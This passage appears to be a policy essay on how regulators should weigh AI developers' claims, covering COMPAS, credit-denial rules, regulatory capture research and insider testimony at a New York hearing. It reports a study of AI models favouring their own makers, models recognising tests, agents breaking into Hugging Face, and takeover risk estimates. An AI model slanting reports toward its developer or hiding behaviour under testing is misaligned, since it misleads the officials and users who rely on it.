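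The publicity also led outsiders to intervene. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of Harvard's experiments in 1976, and the city passed its own ordinance the next year. Scientists who only wanted to be left alone would have been unlikely to announce that their work might be dangerous. Most likely, they were sincerely worried and also preferred to write the rules themselves. Legislators who receive a similar warning from AI researchers can take it seriously without letting those researchers decide which dangers to discuss.

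### A secret formula in Wisconsin

Berg and his colleagues said they did not know, but Northpointe, the software company in *State v. Loomis* (2016), knew and would not tell. Eric Loomis had admitted fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the Wisconsin judge received a report from Northpointe's program, COMPAS, which estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The report rated Loomis a high risk. The judge cited the rating and sent him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the rating because Northpointe treated its method of weighing the answers as a trade secret.

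The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information about himself for mistakes, and that the score had not decided the outcome. It required future reports to carry written warnings, including one about the secrecy. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but thought the court's poor understanding of COMPAS was a serious problem. Her colleagues had turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief.

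The program could be explained. According to Northpointe's user guide, it calculated the score for violent reoffending by multiplying a handful of items, such as the person's age and history of violence, by fixed weights and adding up the results. Anyone with the weights could have worked out by hand how much each item contributed to the score. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Secrecy may therefore have protected the company by keeping customers from noticing how simple a product they were paying for.

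Offering confidentiality often lets an official tell whether a company is withholding an explanation or doesn't have one. Courts routinely let experts inspect trade secrets on condition that they don't reveal them. If a company can explain its system under those terms, the obstacle was secrecy. If it has nothing more to show, it probably doesn't know. An official can also change one input and ask the company to predict the new output before running the system. Northpointe could have made that prediction with a calculator, but a frontier AI developer usually could not, even if it were willing.

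### Lenders must give reasons

American lenders have less room for either excuse. Federal law requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that under Regulation B, which sets out the details, the lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

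The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to opaque models. The CFPB (2022) confirmed in a circular that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the agency also said in the circular that lenders may not use such an algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB (2023) later said that lenders may not tick reasons on the agency's sample form when none of them is the real one.

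A complex model can make it hard to identify the real reason for rejecting a loan applicant. Suppose an applicant falls 50 points short. Raising either her income or her length of employment to the average would add 5 points, but raising both would add 60. If the lender changes income first, income accounts for 5 points and employment for 55. If it changes employment first, the figures are reversed. A popular method called Shapley values averages over every possible order and credits each factor with 30 points. This is a reasonable convention, but the equal split comes from the averaging, and the applicant would not learn from it that improving only one factor would hardly help.

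In Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), lenders' lawyers objected that the 2023 guidance asked for far more detail than the agency's own form, which offers broad reasons such as "unable to verify income". They also argued that the guidance had nothing to do with AI, since it would apply whenever a lender used unusual data. That is fair, but it also shows that the agency was not singling out AI for a harsher rule.

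The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The duty survives because it never came from the circulars. Under the CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, lenders must still disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The agency amended the regulation in April 2026, but the main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, the discouraging of applicants and special lending programmes. Without the agency's explicit statement that an opaque model is no excuse, lenders could now try to argue that it is one, though the wording of the rule gives them little support.

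One report, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), describes a "Circular 2026-03", dated 5 May 2026, that brings back the guidance. Its number and content closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so this may be an error, and a lender or official should find the original circular before relying on it.

Other authorities have taken different approaches. In November 2026, the campaign group Better Markets complained that new AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, did not address loan refusals without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). From January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for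 banks*, 2026).

The European Union's highest court ruled on a similar duty in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure actually applied to her data, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) questions whether such explanations help much. It cites German research showing that the most popular explanation methods show at most which facts the model used, and do not let people determine whether the decision about them was wrong.

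### When a true disclaimer is no excuse

Under the CFPB's 2022 reading of the law, a lender that said it could not explain its model would not have been excused, even if the claim was true. The statement would have amounted to an admission that the lender was using the model unlawfully. An AI regulator with a similar rule could sometimes act on a developer's disclaimer without first finding out whether it was true.

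The rule also affects how far officials can believe a company that says it can't explain its model. Companies that could explain their models have a reason to say they can't if that excuses them from a duty. Few would say so falsely if it barred them from using the model, but companies would then be tempted to invent reasons. Officials can test for this by changing the stated factor in a sample of refused applications and rerunning them. If a bank told people it had refused them because of their income, but a much higher income did not change their scores, the reason it gave was wrong or at best incomplete.

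The main objection is that such a rule may keep useful systems off the market. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, argues that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use it (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). Suppose an explainable model approves 8,000 of 10,000 applicants, and an opaque one approves 8,400 with the same 5% default rate. Banning the opaque model would deny loans to about 380 people who would have repaid them. Medicine offers a precedent for allowing opaque models. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without fully knowing how it works, and drug regulators will approve a medicine with an unknown mechanism if trials show that it is safe and effective.

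The comparison with medicine depends on being able to see the results. A trial follows the patients who did not get the drug as well as those who did, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its default rate can be low even if it wrongly turns away thousands of people. A stated reason is one of the few ways a rejected applicant can discover that the bank had the wrong income on file. A bank could also learn more by lending to a small random sample of the people its model rejects. Regulators would then have a better case for accepting a less complete explanation.

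AI developers' disclaimers call for the same distinction. If a model only drafts routine letters, insisting on an explanation of its inner workings would mean giving up a useful product for little extra safety. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, regulators cannot wait to see the results of its use. A developer may be entirely honest when it says it can neither explain such a model nor measure the danger in some other convincing way, but that inability is a reason to restrict the model.

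## How does dependence on industry knowledge affect a regulator?

Officials judge a developer's claims partly by what they already know, and much of what they know about AI comes from developers. Officials who get their data, their vocabulary and some of their colleagues from an industry may find its claims plausible for reasons unrelated to their truth.

Researchers study this danger as part of regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Scholars have suggested several ways this could happen, some with much better evidence than others.

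### Organised companies and unorganised citizens

In the best-known account of how industries influence regulation, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because a few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of people with a little at stake. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million a year to five companies and costs 100 million consumers $1.50 each. Each company gains $20 million, so it has good reason to hire lawyers, commission studies and send engineers to explain them. A consumer has little reason to spend an afternoon opposing the rule to save $1.50. Legislators will therefore see evidence mostly from the companies, and may pass the rule even though it costs the public more than the companies gain.

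Stigler's examples included occupational licensing and American states' limits on truck weights. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where trucking was less of a threat to the railways. But Stigler also told researchers to infer a rule's purpose from its effects, and Carpenter and Moss object that this makes capture too easy to find, because almost every rule benefits somebody. Engstrom (2013) went further, writing that it is hard to find solid evidence that this kind of capture exists, and that concentrated interests often lose.

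Stigler was mainly worried about established companies using rules to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter argue in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that the more common danger today is corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or removed. Critics accuse AI developers of both.

### Agencies that hide what they know

In a 1991 model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, a regulatory agency sometimes finds proof that a firm's costs are low. The agency cannot forge such proof, but it can hide it from the legislature, and the firm then keeps profits that the legislature would have taken away. The firm is therefore willing to reward the agency for its silence.

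The same reasoning applies to a failed safety test. Suppose the failure would cost a developer $50 million in delays if legislators heard about it. The developer can't pay officials in cash, so it hints at future jobs and other favours, which are worth only 20 cents to the officials for every dollar they cost the developer. It would spend at most $50 million on these favours, so they would be worth at most $10 million to the officials. The legislature could reward officials with more than that for reporting the failure, or it could reduce what the developer gains from silence. For example, if the law let developers release models in small stages, so that one failed test cost only $5 million, the favours would be worth at most $1 million.

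Laffont and Tirole concluded that an industry has most power over an agency when the industry wants to keep the legislature ignorant. Their model explains why a legislature should not treat one agency's silence as proof that nothing is wrong. The model is less useful for estimating how often officials conceal information, because Laffont and Tirole's book on the subject contains no empirical test of the theory, as Carpenter and Moss point out.

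### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

An agency can also become dependent on companies that hide nothing from it. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argued that American law encourages companies to send regulators too much information. Agencies have to consider the comments they receive, and a company that leaves a point out of its comments usually can't raise it in court later. Neither Congress nor the courts require anyone to trim what they submit. If a company files 5,000 pages and a small charity's only analyst can read 50 a day, the analyst needs 100 working days, and the agency may stop accepting comments before then.

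In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) measured who took part in making 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution issued between 1994 and 2009. They chose the EPA partly because it had a reputation for resisting bribes, gifts and cosy relationships. Law students used the agency's records to count its contacts with each group.

| Average per rule | Industry | Public-interest groups |
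|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the EPA published a proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which the group commented | 100% | 48% |

Industry had another 86 written exchanges per rule with the EPA in response to the agency's formal requests for information. State regulators had nine contacts. Much of the discussion therefore took place before the public could read a proposal. One corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with supporting data, and giving it to the agency before the agency had really started work.

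The EPA had good reason to welcome this help, because it had to base each limit on the best pollution controls already in use, and the companies knew how their own plants worked. One official said that without industry the agency would write rules that were "ridiculous because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

After the comment period, the EPA made about 13 significant changes to the average rule, and 83% of the changes weakened it. This is limited evidence of industry influence, because the researchers could not tell large changes from small ones and assumed that industry had asked for every change that weakened a rule. Their coders also disagreed often about some categories. More importantly, an agency should weaken a requirement if it discovers that the requirement won't work, and the figures can't separate such corrections from concessions to industry. On about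 half the rules, no public-interest group filed a comment that might have helped the EPA tell them apart.

Courts did little to make up for this. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* reports that judges reviewed only 8% of the same 90 rules. Many disputes ended in private settlements, and public-interest groups were often missing from those too. In an earlier rule on wood preservatives, 267 people and organisations commented but only three groups went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won changes during the comment period but did not go to court, and the litigation undid some of those changes.

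An AI regulator faces the same imbalance, since few outsiders can discuss the details of a training run. It could record every contact from the first meeting onward, and ask one of its own staff to argue against the developer when nobody else does. Wagner's argument also suggests that a general duty to disclose adverse results, which the regulator needed in the Boeing 737 MAX case, would not be enough on its own. A developer could comply by burying one alarming result among 20,000 pages of reassuring ones, so the rule should also require a short index that lists the failures first.

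### Shared outlook and status

Officials may sincerely come to favour an industry. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, suggested that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they look up to and people they know socially. He cited experiments in which these influences worked even when they had no rational basis. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another study, players offered more money to people labelled "stars" for their performance on a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had chosen them more or less at random.

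Bank supervision offers an example of the first influence. In 2010, staff of a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to a bank regulator's employee, whom he mistook for one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you," and named the regulator they worked for.

None of this proves that friendship or admiration caused any particular decision. Financial regulators may have relaxed their rules before the 2008 crisis because they found the economic arguments for doing so convincing, as did many independent economists. Kwak (2016) conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that such influence is hard to prove, because regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes.

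Officials who depend on industry knowledge can still take precautions. For example, an official who received the Andreessen Horowitz letter on black boxes could have asked a colleague to assess its technical claim with the famous names removed. Reiss (2014) warns against treating every close relationship with companies as harmful, because regulators also learn from them. Removing the names from a claim lets regulators keep learning from companies.

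### When an industry pays for the research

A regulator that distrusts a company's own statements may turn to published research, but the industry may have funded that too. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After they adjusted for each article's quality, topic, date and peer review status, the odds of that conclusion were about 88 times as high for authors with industry ties. This estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, but even the lower bound is a large difference.

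Passive smoking is harmful, so these counts show roughly how often each group of authors wrongly called it safe. Those with industry ties did so 94% of the time, and those without did so 13% of the time. Even if both groups would always have called it safe had it been safe, the likelihood ratio of a "safe" conclusion would be at most 1.07 for the first group and 7.5 for the second. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that passive smoking was safe should have moved to no more than 52% after reading that conclusion in an industry-linked review, but might have moved as far as 88% after reading it in one of the others.

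The tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, in which case the money did not change anyone's mind. The difference matters for judging the scientists' honesty, but their reviews would be uninformative either way.

Tobacco is an extreme case, and research on drugs and medical devices is a more typical one. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined comparisons of company-funded studies with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would.

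The sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual checks of method and slightly better on blinding, which means concealing from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment. A sponsor can run a trial properly and still favour its product by testing it against a weak alternative or publishing only the trials that went well. (Companies may also choose to fund trials of promising drugs.) An AI developer has the same opportunities when it chooses which tests to report and which rival models to compare with its own. An official who checks only whether a developer ran a test correctly would miss this, and should also ask who chose the test, what else they could have chosen and, when an outside evaluator ran it, who paid.

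### Lobbying, staff and technical capacity in AI

The most detailed study of the industry's influence on American AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with policy experts from January and February 2024, almost three years ago. Kevin Wei, then a fellow at the research organisation RAND, conducted the interviews. In 15 of them, experts said that companies influenced which issues reached the agenda. They also described influence through advocacy in 13 interviews, academics in 10, control over information in 9, and status and the media in 7 each.

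Most of the interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about its influence. A majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas most public argument at the time was about rules that would protect the leading companies. The sample was small and included only two people with experience as congressional staff and nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Wei also showed the interviewees a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, which may have prompted some of their answers.

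Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. OpenAI's disclosed federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. The industry has spent far more on elections, funding both sides of the debate over how strict the rules should be. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that favours lighter regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

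People also move between government and the developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic, and Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI before he became the institute's head of AI safety. Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister had complained about AI companies marking their own homework, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. These few prominent examples don't show how common such moves are, and a government that refused to hire from developers would have trouble finding people who had trained a frontier model. Kwak's argument suggests watching for a subtler influence than the promise of a job, since officials and company staff may come to see themselves as members of one profession.

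Governments depend less on developers if they can run their own tests. Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute, which the Trump administration has since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute's 999 simulated runs with Astra produced evidence about the model's conduct that OpenAI had not supplied. But the institute has relied on agreements with developers for early access to models. Testing a model also can't show what happened during training or what the developer's other tests found, so even a government with capable testers needs to demand records.

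### AI models that go easy on their makers

Short-staffed officials may ask an AI model to summarise the evidence, and that model may favour the company under review. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked about them in 25 ways. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was, without being told whose it was.

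Some models are more favourable to every company, and some stories are less damaging, so the researchers had to allow for both. Suppose a company's models score 0.60 on stories about their maker and 0.50 on stories about other companies, where 1 is entirely favourable. If other companies' models also score 0.02 higher on that maker's stories, those stories are probably a little less damaging, and the remaining 0.08 of the gap is the models' partiality towards their maker.

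| Company | Estimated partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

These effects are modest, and an official reading one answer would not notice them. They could still matter to an agency that used the same model for thousands of summaries, because the errors would all be in the same direction. In one example, a user described a customer's month-long wait for Anthropic to fix a billing problem and asked how to respond. Claude Opus 4.7 advised making no significant change to the relationship.

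Finke and Casper could not tell why the models did this. A company might have trained its models to protect its reputation, or caused the bias by accident, such as by training them on its employees' writing. The bias might also have arisen without anyone causing it. At each of the four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest model was the least biased. The bias may be fading, or newer models may be better at detecting tests. Developers have since released newer models, so the figures may no longer apply. An agency can avoid much of the risk by never using a company's model to assess that company, and by comparing summaries from the models of at least two other companies.

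### How much evidence would prove capture?

Regulatory capture is easy to allege, but The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out that laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can also produce policies that favour one group. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence in the records that broadcasters had put improper pressure on the Federal Radio Commission over its 1927 refusal to widen the broadcast band. Historians had long treated that refusal as a classic case of established stations shutting out competitors, but every major interest group, including listeners, had supported it.

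Carpenter and Moss therefore ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things. The first is what the public interest required, stated in terms that someone could prove wrong. The second is that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward the industry. The third is that the industry not only intended the shift but also acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

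Moss and Carpenter treat capture as a matter of degree. If a rule brings $100 million in benefits and costs $60 million, and industry influence wastes $15 million of the benefits, the public is still $25 million better off with the rule. They call this weak capture, and the remedy is to repair the rule. If the influence wasted $50 million, the public would be better off without the rule, which would be strong capture. They suspect that strong capture is rare.

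This test applies to both of the current accusations about AI. The first is that companies exaggerate danger to get rules that favor them. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that developers' talk of danger was leading toward a licensing system that would give a few companies control of the technology. He noted that many of the people who wrote a paper proposing such rules had connections to OpenAI and Google. The opposite accusation is that companies use reassurance to keep rules weak. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, argue more broadly that the industry controls both the narrative and the regulation. They found 27 established patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of major AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports are good evidence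 of what companies said and did, but they seldom show what officials would have decided otherwise, so a single decision makes a better test. One such decision came in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order on AI testing that Andreessen Horowitz had opposed.

| What an accuser must show | Warnings captured the regulator | Reassurances captured the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| What the public interest required | Wide access to powerful models, which Howard thinks is safer; others disagree | Keeping the testing order, which its critics thought harmful |
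| A shift toward the industry | Congress has not created a licence for frontier models | Trump revoked the order |
| Industry action that plausibly caused it | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but no licence followed | Andreessen Horowitz opposed the order and its founders backed Trump, but his party had publicly promised repeal |

The charge that developers use warnings to gain an advantage fails at the second step, at least in the United States. The strictest federal action so far, the export controls of June 2026, restricted Anthropic, the company that critics most often accuse of doing this. But Howard was mainly predicting what a licensing board would become, and he could still prove right if Congress creates one.

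The charge of capture is stronger against reassurances, because policy did move in the direction the firm wanted, but it is still unproven. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to be capture when voters have approved it than when an agency does it quietly, and Trump had campaigned on repeal. There is also no sign that the false sentence about black boxes influenced his decision. To prove the charge, an investigator would need evidence such as internal messages showing that officials relied on the claim, or a draft rule that they weakened after hearing it.

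Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, because companies rarely document an intention to harm the public. That is a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding false accusations, but regulators need much less evidence when they are only protecting themselves. In the same collection of essays, the political scientist Nolan McCarty showed that policy on a complex subject can favor an industry even when officials act in good faith, because they need the industry's information. An agency can log its meetings, pay for an opposing expert or run its own test without accusing anyone of capture.

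## Do dissenting and departing employees deserve more weight?

On 5 October 2026, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the New York City Council that their companies took safety seriously. Former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the council that the companies were racing to build technology they did not know how to control. Because these former employees had worked inside the companies and no longer spoke for them, people may be inclined to believe everything they said.

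### The New York hearing

The council was weighing ten AI bills and called all 51 members together for the first time since 2022. The hearing lasted more than ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, which offers the full record for download.

Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that three of the four company witnesses worked in policy. The fourth, Logan Graham, runs the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena, and the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, planned to go to court over its absence.

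Menin asked each company witness to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". None gave a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*).

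Her frustration is understandable, but a number would not have helped her much. The question set no date and did not define a catastrophe, so nobody could have judged an answer right or wrong. More usefully, Dwyer also said that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. A council member could have asked to see the case OpenAI made before it trained Astra, and the names of any staff who found it unconvincing. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI had warned that it might soon lose much of its confidence in detecting misbehaviour.

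The former employees were more willing to give forecasts. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control". Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, gave the council a reason to discount the companies' assurances. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports him saying that the companies were already bad at noticing misaligned models and getting worse, so they were unusually likely to think they had solved a problem when they had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later".

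### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and within days the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

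*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his complaint that the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure on it, and that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He did not accuse either company of faking the work.

In an interview the next day, Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had been at Anthropic for only four months. On its own, the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives a different impression, because it refers to alarm at what he saw in three years at "the lab", when those years covered both companies.

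Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any person.

### What an insider can know

These witnesses mixed reports of past events with predictions. The table sorts some of their statements by how the speaker could have known.

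| Statement | Speaker's source | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the companies' code and people no longer check it very carefully (Coxon) | Worked there until September | Records of who wrote each change and how long a person spent reviewing it |
| Google signed a Pentagon deal while its executives were still evaluating his proposed safeguards (Turner) | Wrote and sent the proposals | Emails, the date of signature and the executives' own accounts |
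| Agents that broke into Hugging Face had reasonable alignment scores, and OpenAI took days to find out (Kokotajlo) | Second-hand, since he left OpenAI in 2024 | OpenAI's test results and monitoring logs |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger) | Leads the work | A request for the plan |
| The chance of an AI takeover is about one in three (Turner) | Personal judgment | Nothing that would arrive in time |

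Turner's account shows how useful a first-hand fact can be to an official. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, who, Turner said, had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. The account includes a document and a date, and it names three other people who could contradict it. Turner had published it in July, before the council called him.

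Eight days after the New York hearing, Larter gave evidence to a House of Commons committee, according to the witness list in UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how the committee heard former employees first, then put their evidence directly to a panel of company representatives. Turner was not a witness there, but members who had followed his testimony could have asked Larter whether it was true. Confirmation would show only that Google overrode an internal objection or went ahead before resolving it, not that the deal was bad.

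Someone who was in the room when a company skipped a test knows that it did. To know whether humanity will lose control of AI, the same person would need to know how models that nobody has built will behave, whether researchers will find better ways to control them, and what rival companies and governments will do. A job at a laboratory supplies only a small part of that. Coxon and Turner both had inside access, and their forecasts still differ considerably. (Hubinger's lower figure answers a narrower question, about extinction within a decade, so it does not necessarily conflict with either.)

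Inside access improves some forecasts, such as what the public will be using in six months, because staff see unreleased models. Kokotajlo also has a track record. In 2021 he wrote an essay about what AI would look like by 2026, and many readers have since judged its account of the early years impressively accurate. This is a good reason to listen to him on the pace of progress, but a much weaker reason to listen to him on loss of control, where nobody has a track record.

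Warnings often contain checkable facts that get less attention than their forecasts. Coxon told Mills that models know when they are being tested, and that this was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Apollo Research's measurements of Astra support his claim.

### What leaving proves

Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave them up. Someone exaggerating for effect would probably have waited for the shares and then said the same things, so the timing is good evidence that he was sincere. It is not much evidence that he was right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

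He also still had a financial interest in the industry. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still held shares in OpenAI, and his warning could have raised or lowered their value.

Former employees can also acquire new incentives. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts about AI, and such groups depend on people taking the subject seriously. Coxon went from little-known engineer to leading voice for regulation in less than a month. Even if neither man wanted attention, both would now find it awkward to say publicly that they had been wrong.

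People who resign in protest are also not a random sample of staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 would be seriously alarmed if its safety practices were sound and 150 if they were poor. If one in 50 alarmed researchers resigns publicly in a given year, an official should expect one such resignation that year if the practices are sound and three if they are poor.

| What the official sees in a year | Chance if practices are sound | Chance if practices are poor | Likelihood ratio |
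|---|---|---|---|
| At least one public resignation | 63% | 95% | 1.5 |
| At least three | 8% | 58% | 7 |

Regulators can learn little about a company from a single resignation, but they can learn a good deal from several if each person decided independently. If one famous resignation encourages others, the later ones are weaker evidence.

This argument applies to a former employee's opinion of the company, but much less to the facts they disclose. If one former employee in a thousand produces an email showing that a manager cancelled a safety test, it doesn't matter that the other 999 are content.

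Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. When the council met, Coxon's first-hand knowledge was about a month old, Turner's about four months and Kokotajlo's more than two years. Izaguirre described all three as recently departed, but Kokotajlo had left OpenAI before it built any of the models involved in the 2026 incidents, so he was interpreting the company's disclosures about them as an informed outsider.

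### Staff who stay

Employees who stay and reassure the public deserve the same scrutiny as those who dissent or leave. They have current inside access, but many also hold shares whose value depends on what investors and regulators believe, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public. The companies also chose the staff who spoke in New York.

Selection also biases surveys of the staff who remain. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are alarmed and ten of those 20 leave. A survey of the remaining 90 would find 11% alarmed, and a survey of the leavers would find all of them alarmed, but the true figure was 20%. To get close to that figure, a regulator would have to question everyone who had worked on a model in the past year or two, including those who had left. It would have to do so in confidence because, like NASA's engineers, they may give different answers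 when their managers are not listening.

Hubinger's statement is more informative than most of what either side said in New York. He is the person who would know whether Anthropic has a plan now, and he made the statement while employed there, shortly before a share sale, when the company would presumably have preferred him to say something else. But the *Williamson* ruling on mixed confessions is a reason to assess his remarks one at a time. His belief that Anthropic is "trying its best" favors the company, and the admission beside it doesn't make it more credible. The admission concerns superintelligence, so it doesn't show that Anthropic lacks control of the models it sells now.

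### Whistleblowers in other industries

In 2010, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published the best-known study of who exposes corporate fraud. They traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator responsible for policing such fraud.

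Employees exposed far more fraud where they could be paid for it. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the federal government can receive a share of the money recovered. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere, and the researchers saw no sign that the rewards had produced more baseless suits. But 82% of the employees whose names became public said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

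These figures show that employees often find real frauds, but not how often their accusations are true, because the researchers deliberately left out weak cases, such as lawsuits that courts had dismissed. Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal addressed that question more directly, also in 2010, by comparing companies that whistleblowers had publicly accused with similar companies that nobody had accused. The accused companies were more likely to correct their published accounts later and to face shareholder lawsuits, and their later financial performance was worse. This suggests that the accusations generally had some basis.

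Internal complaints have a more mixed record. NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for employers, has found in recent years that its customers confirm a little over 40% of the reports they investigate. Employers were judging complaints about themselves, which may lower the figure, and many of the reports concern matters like harassment or expenses.

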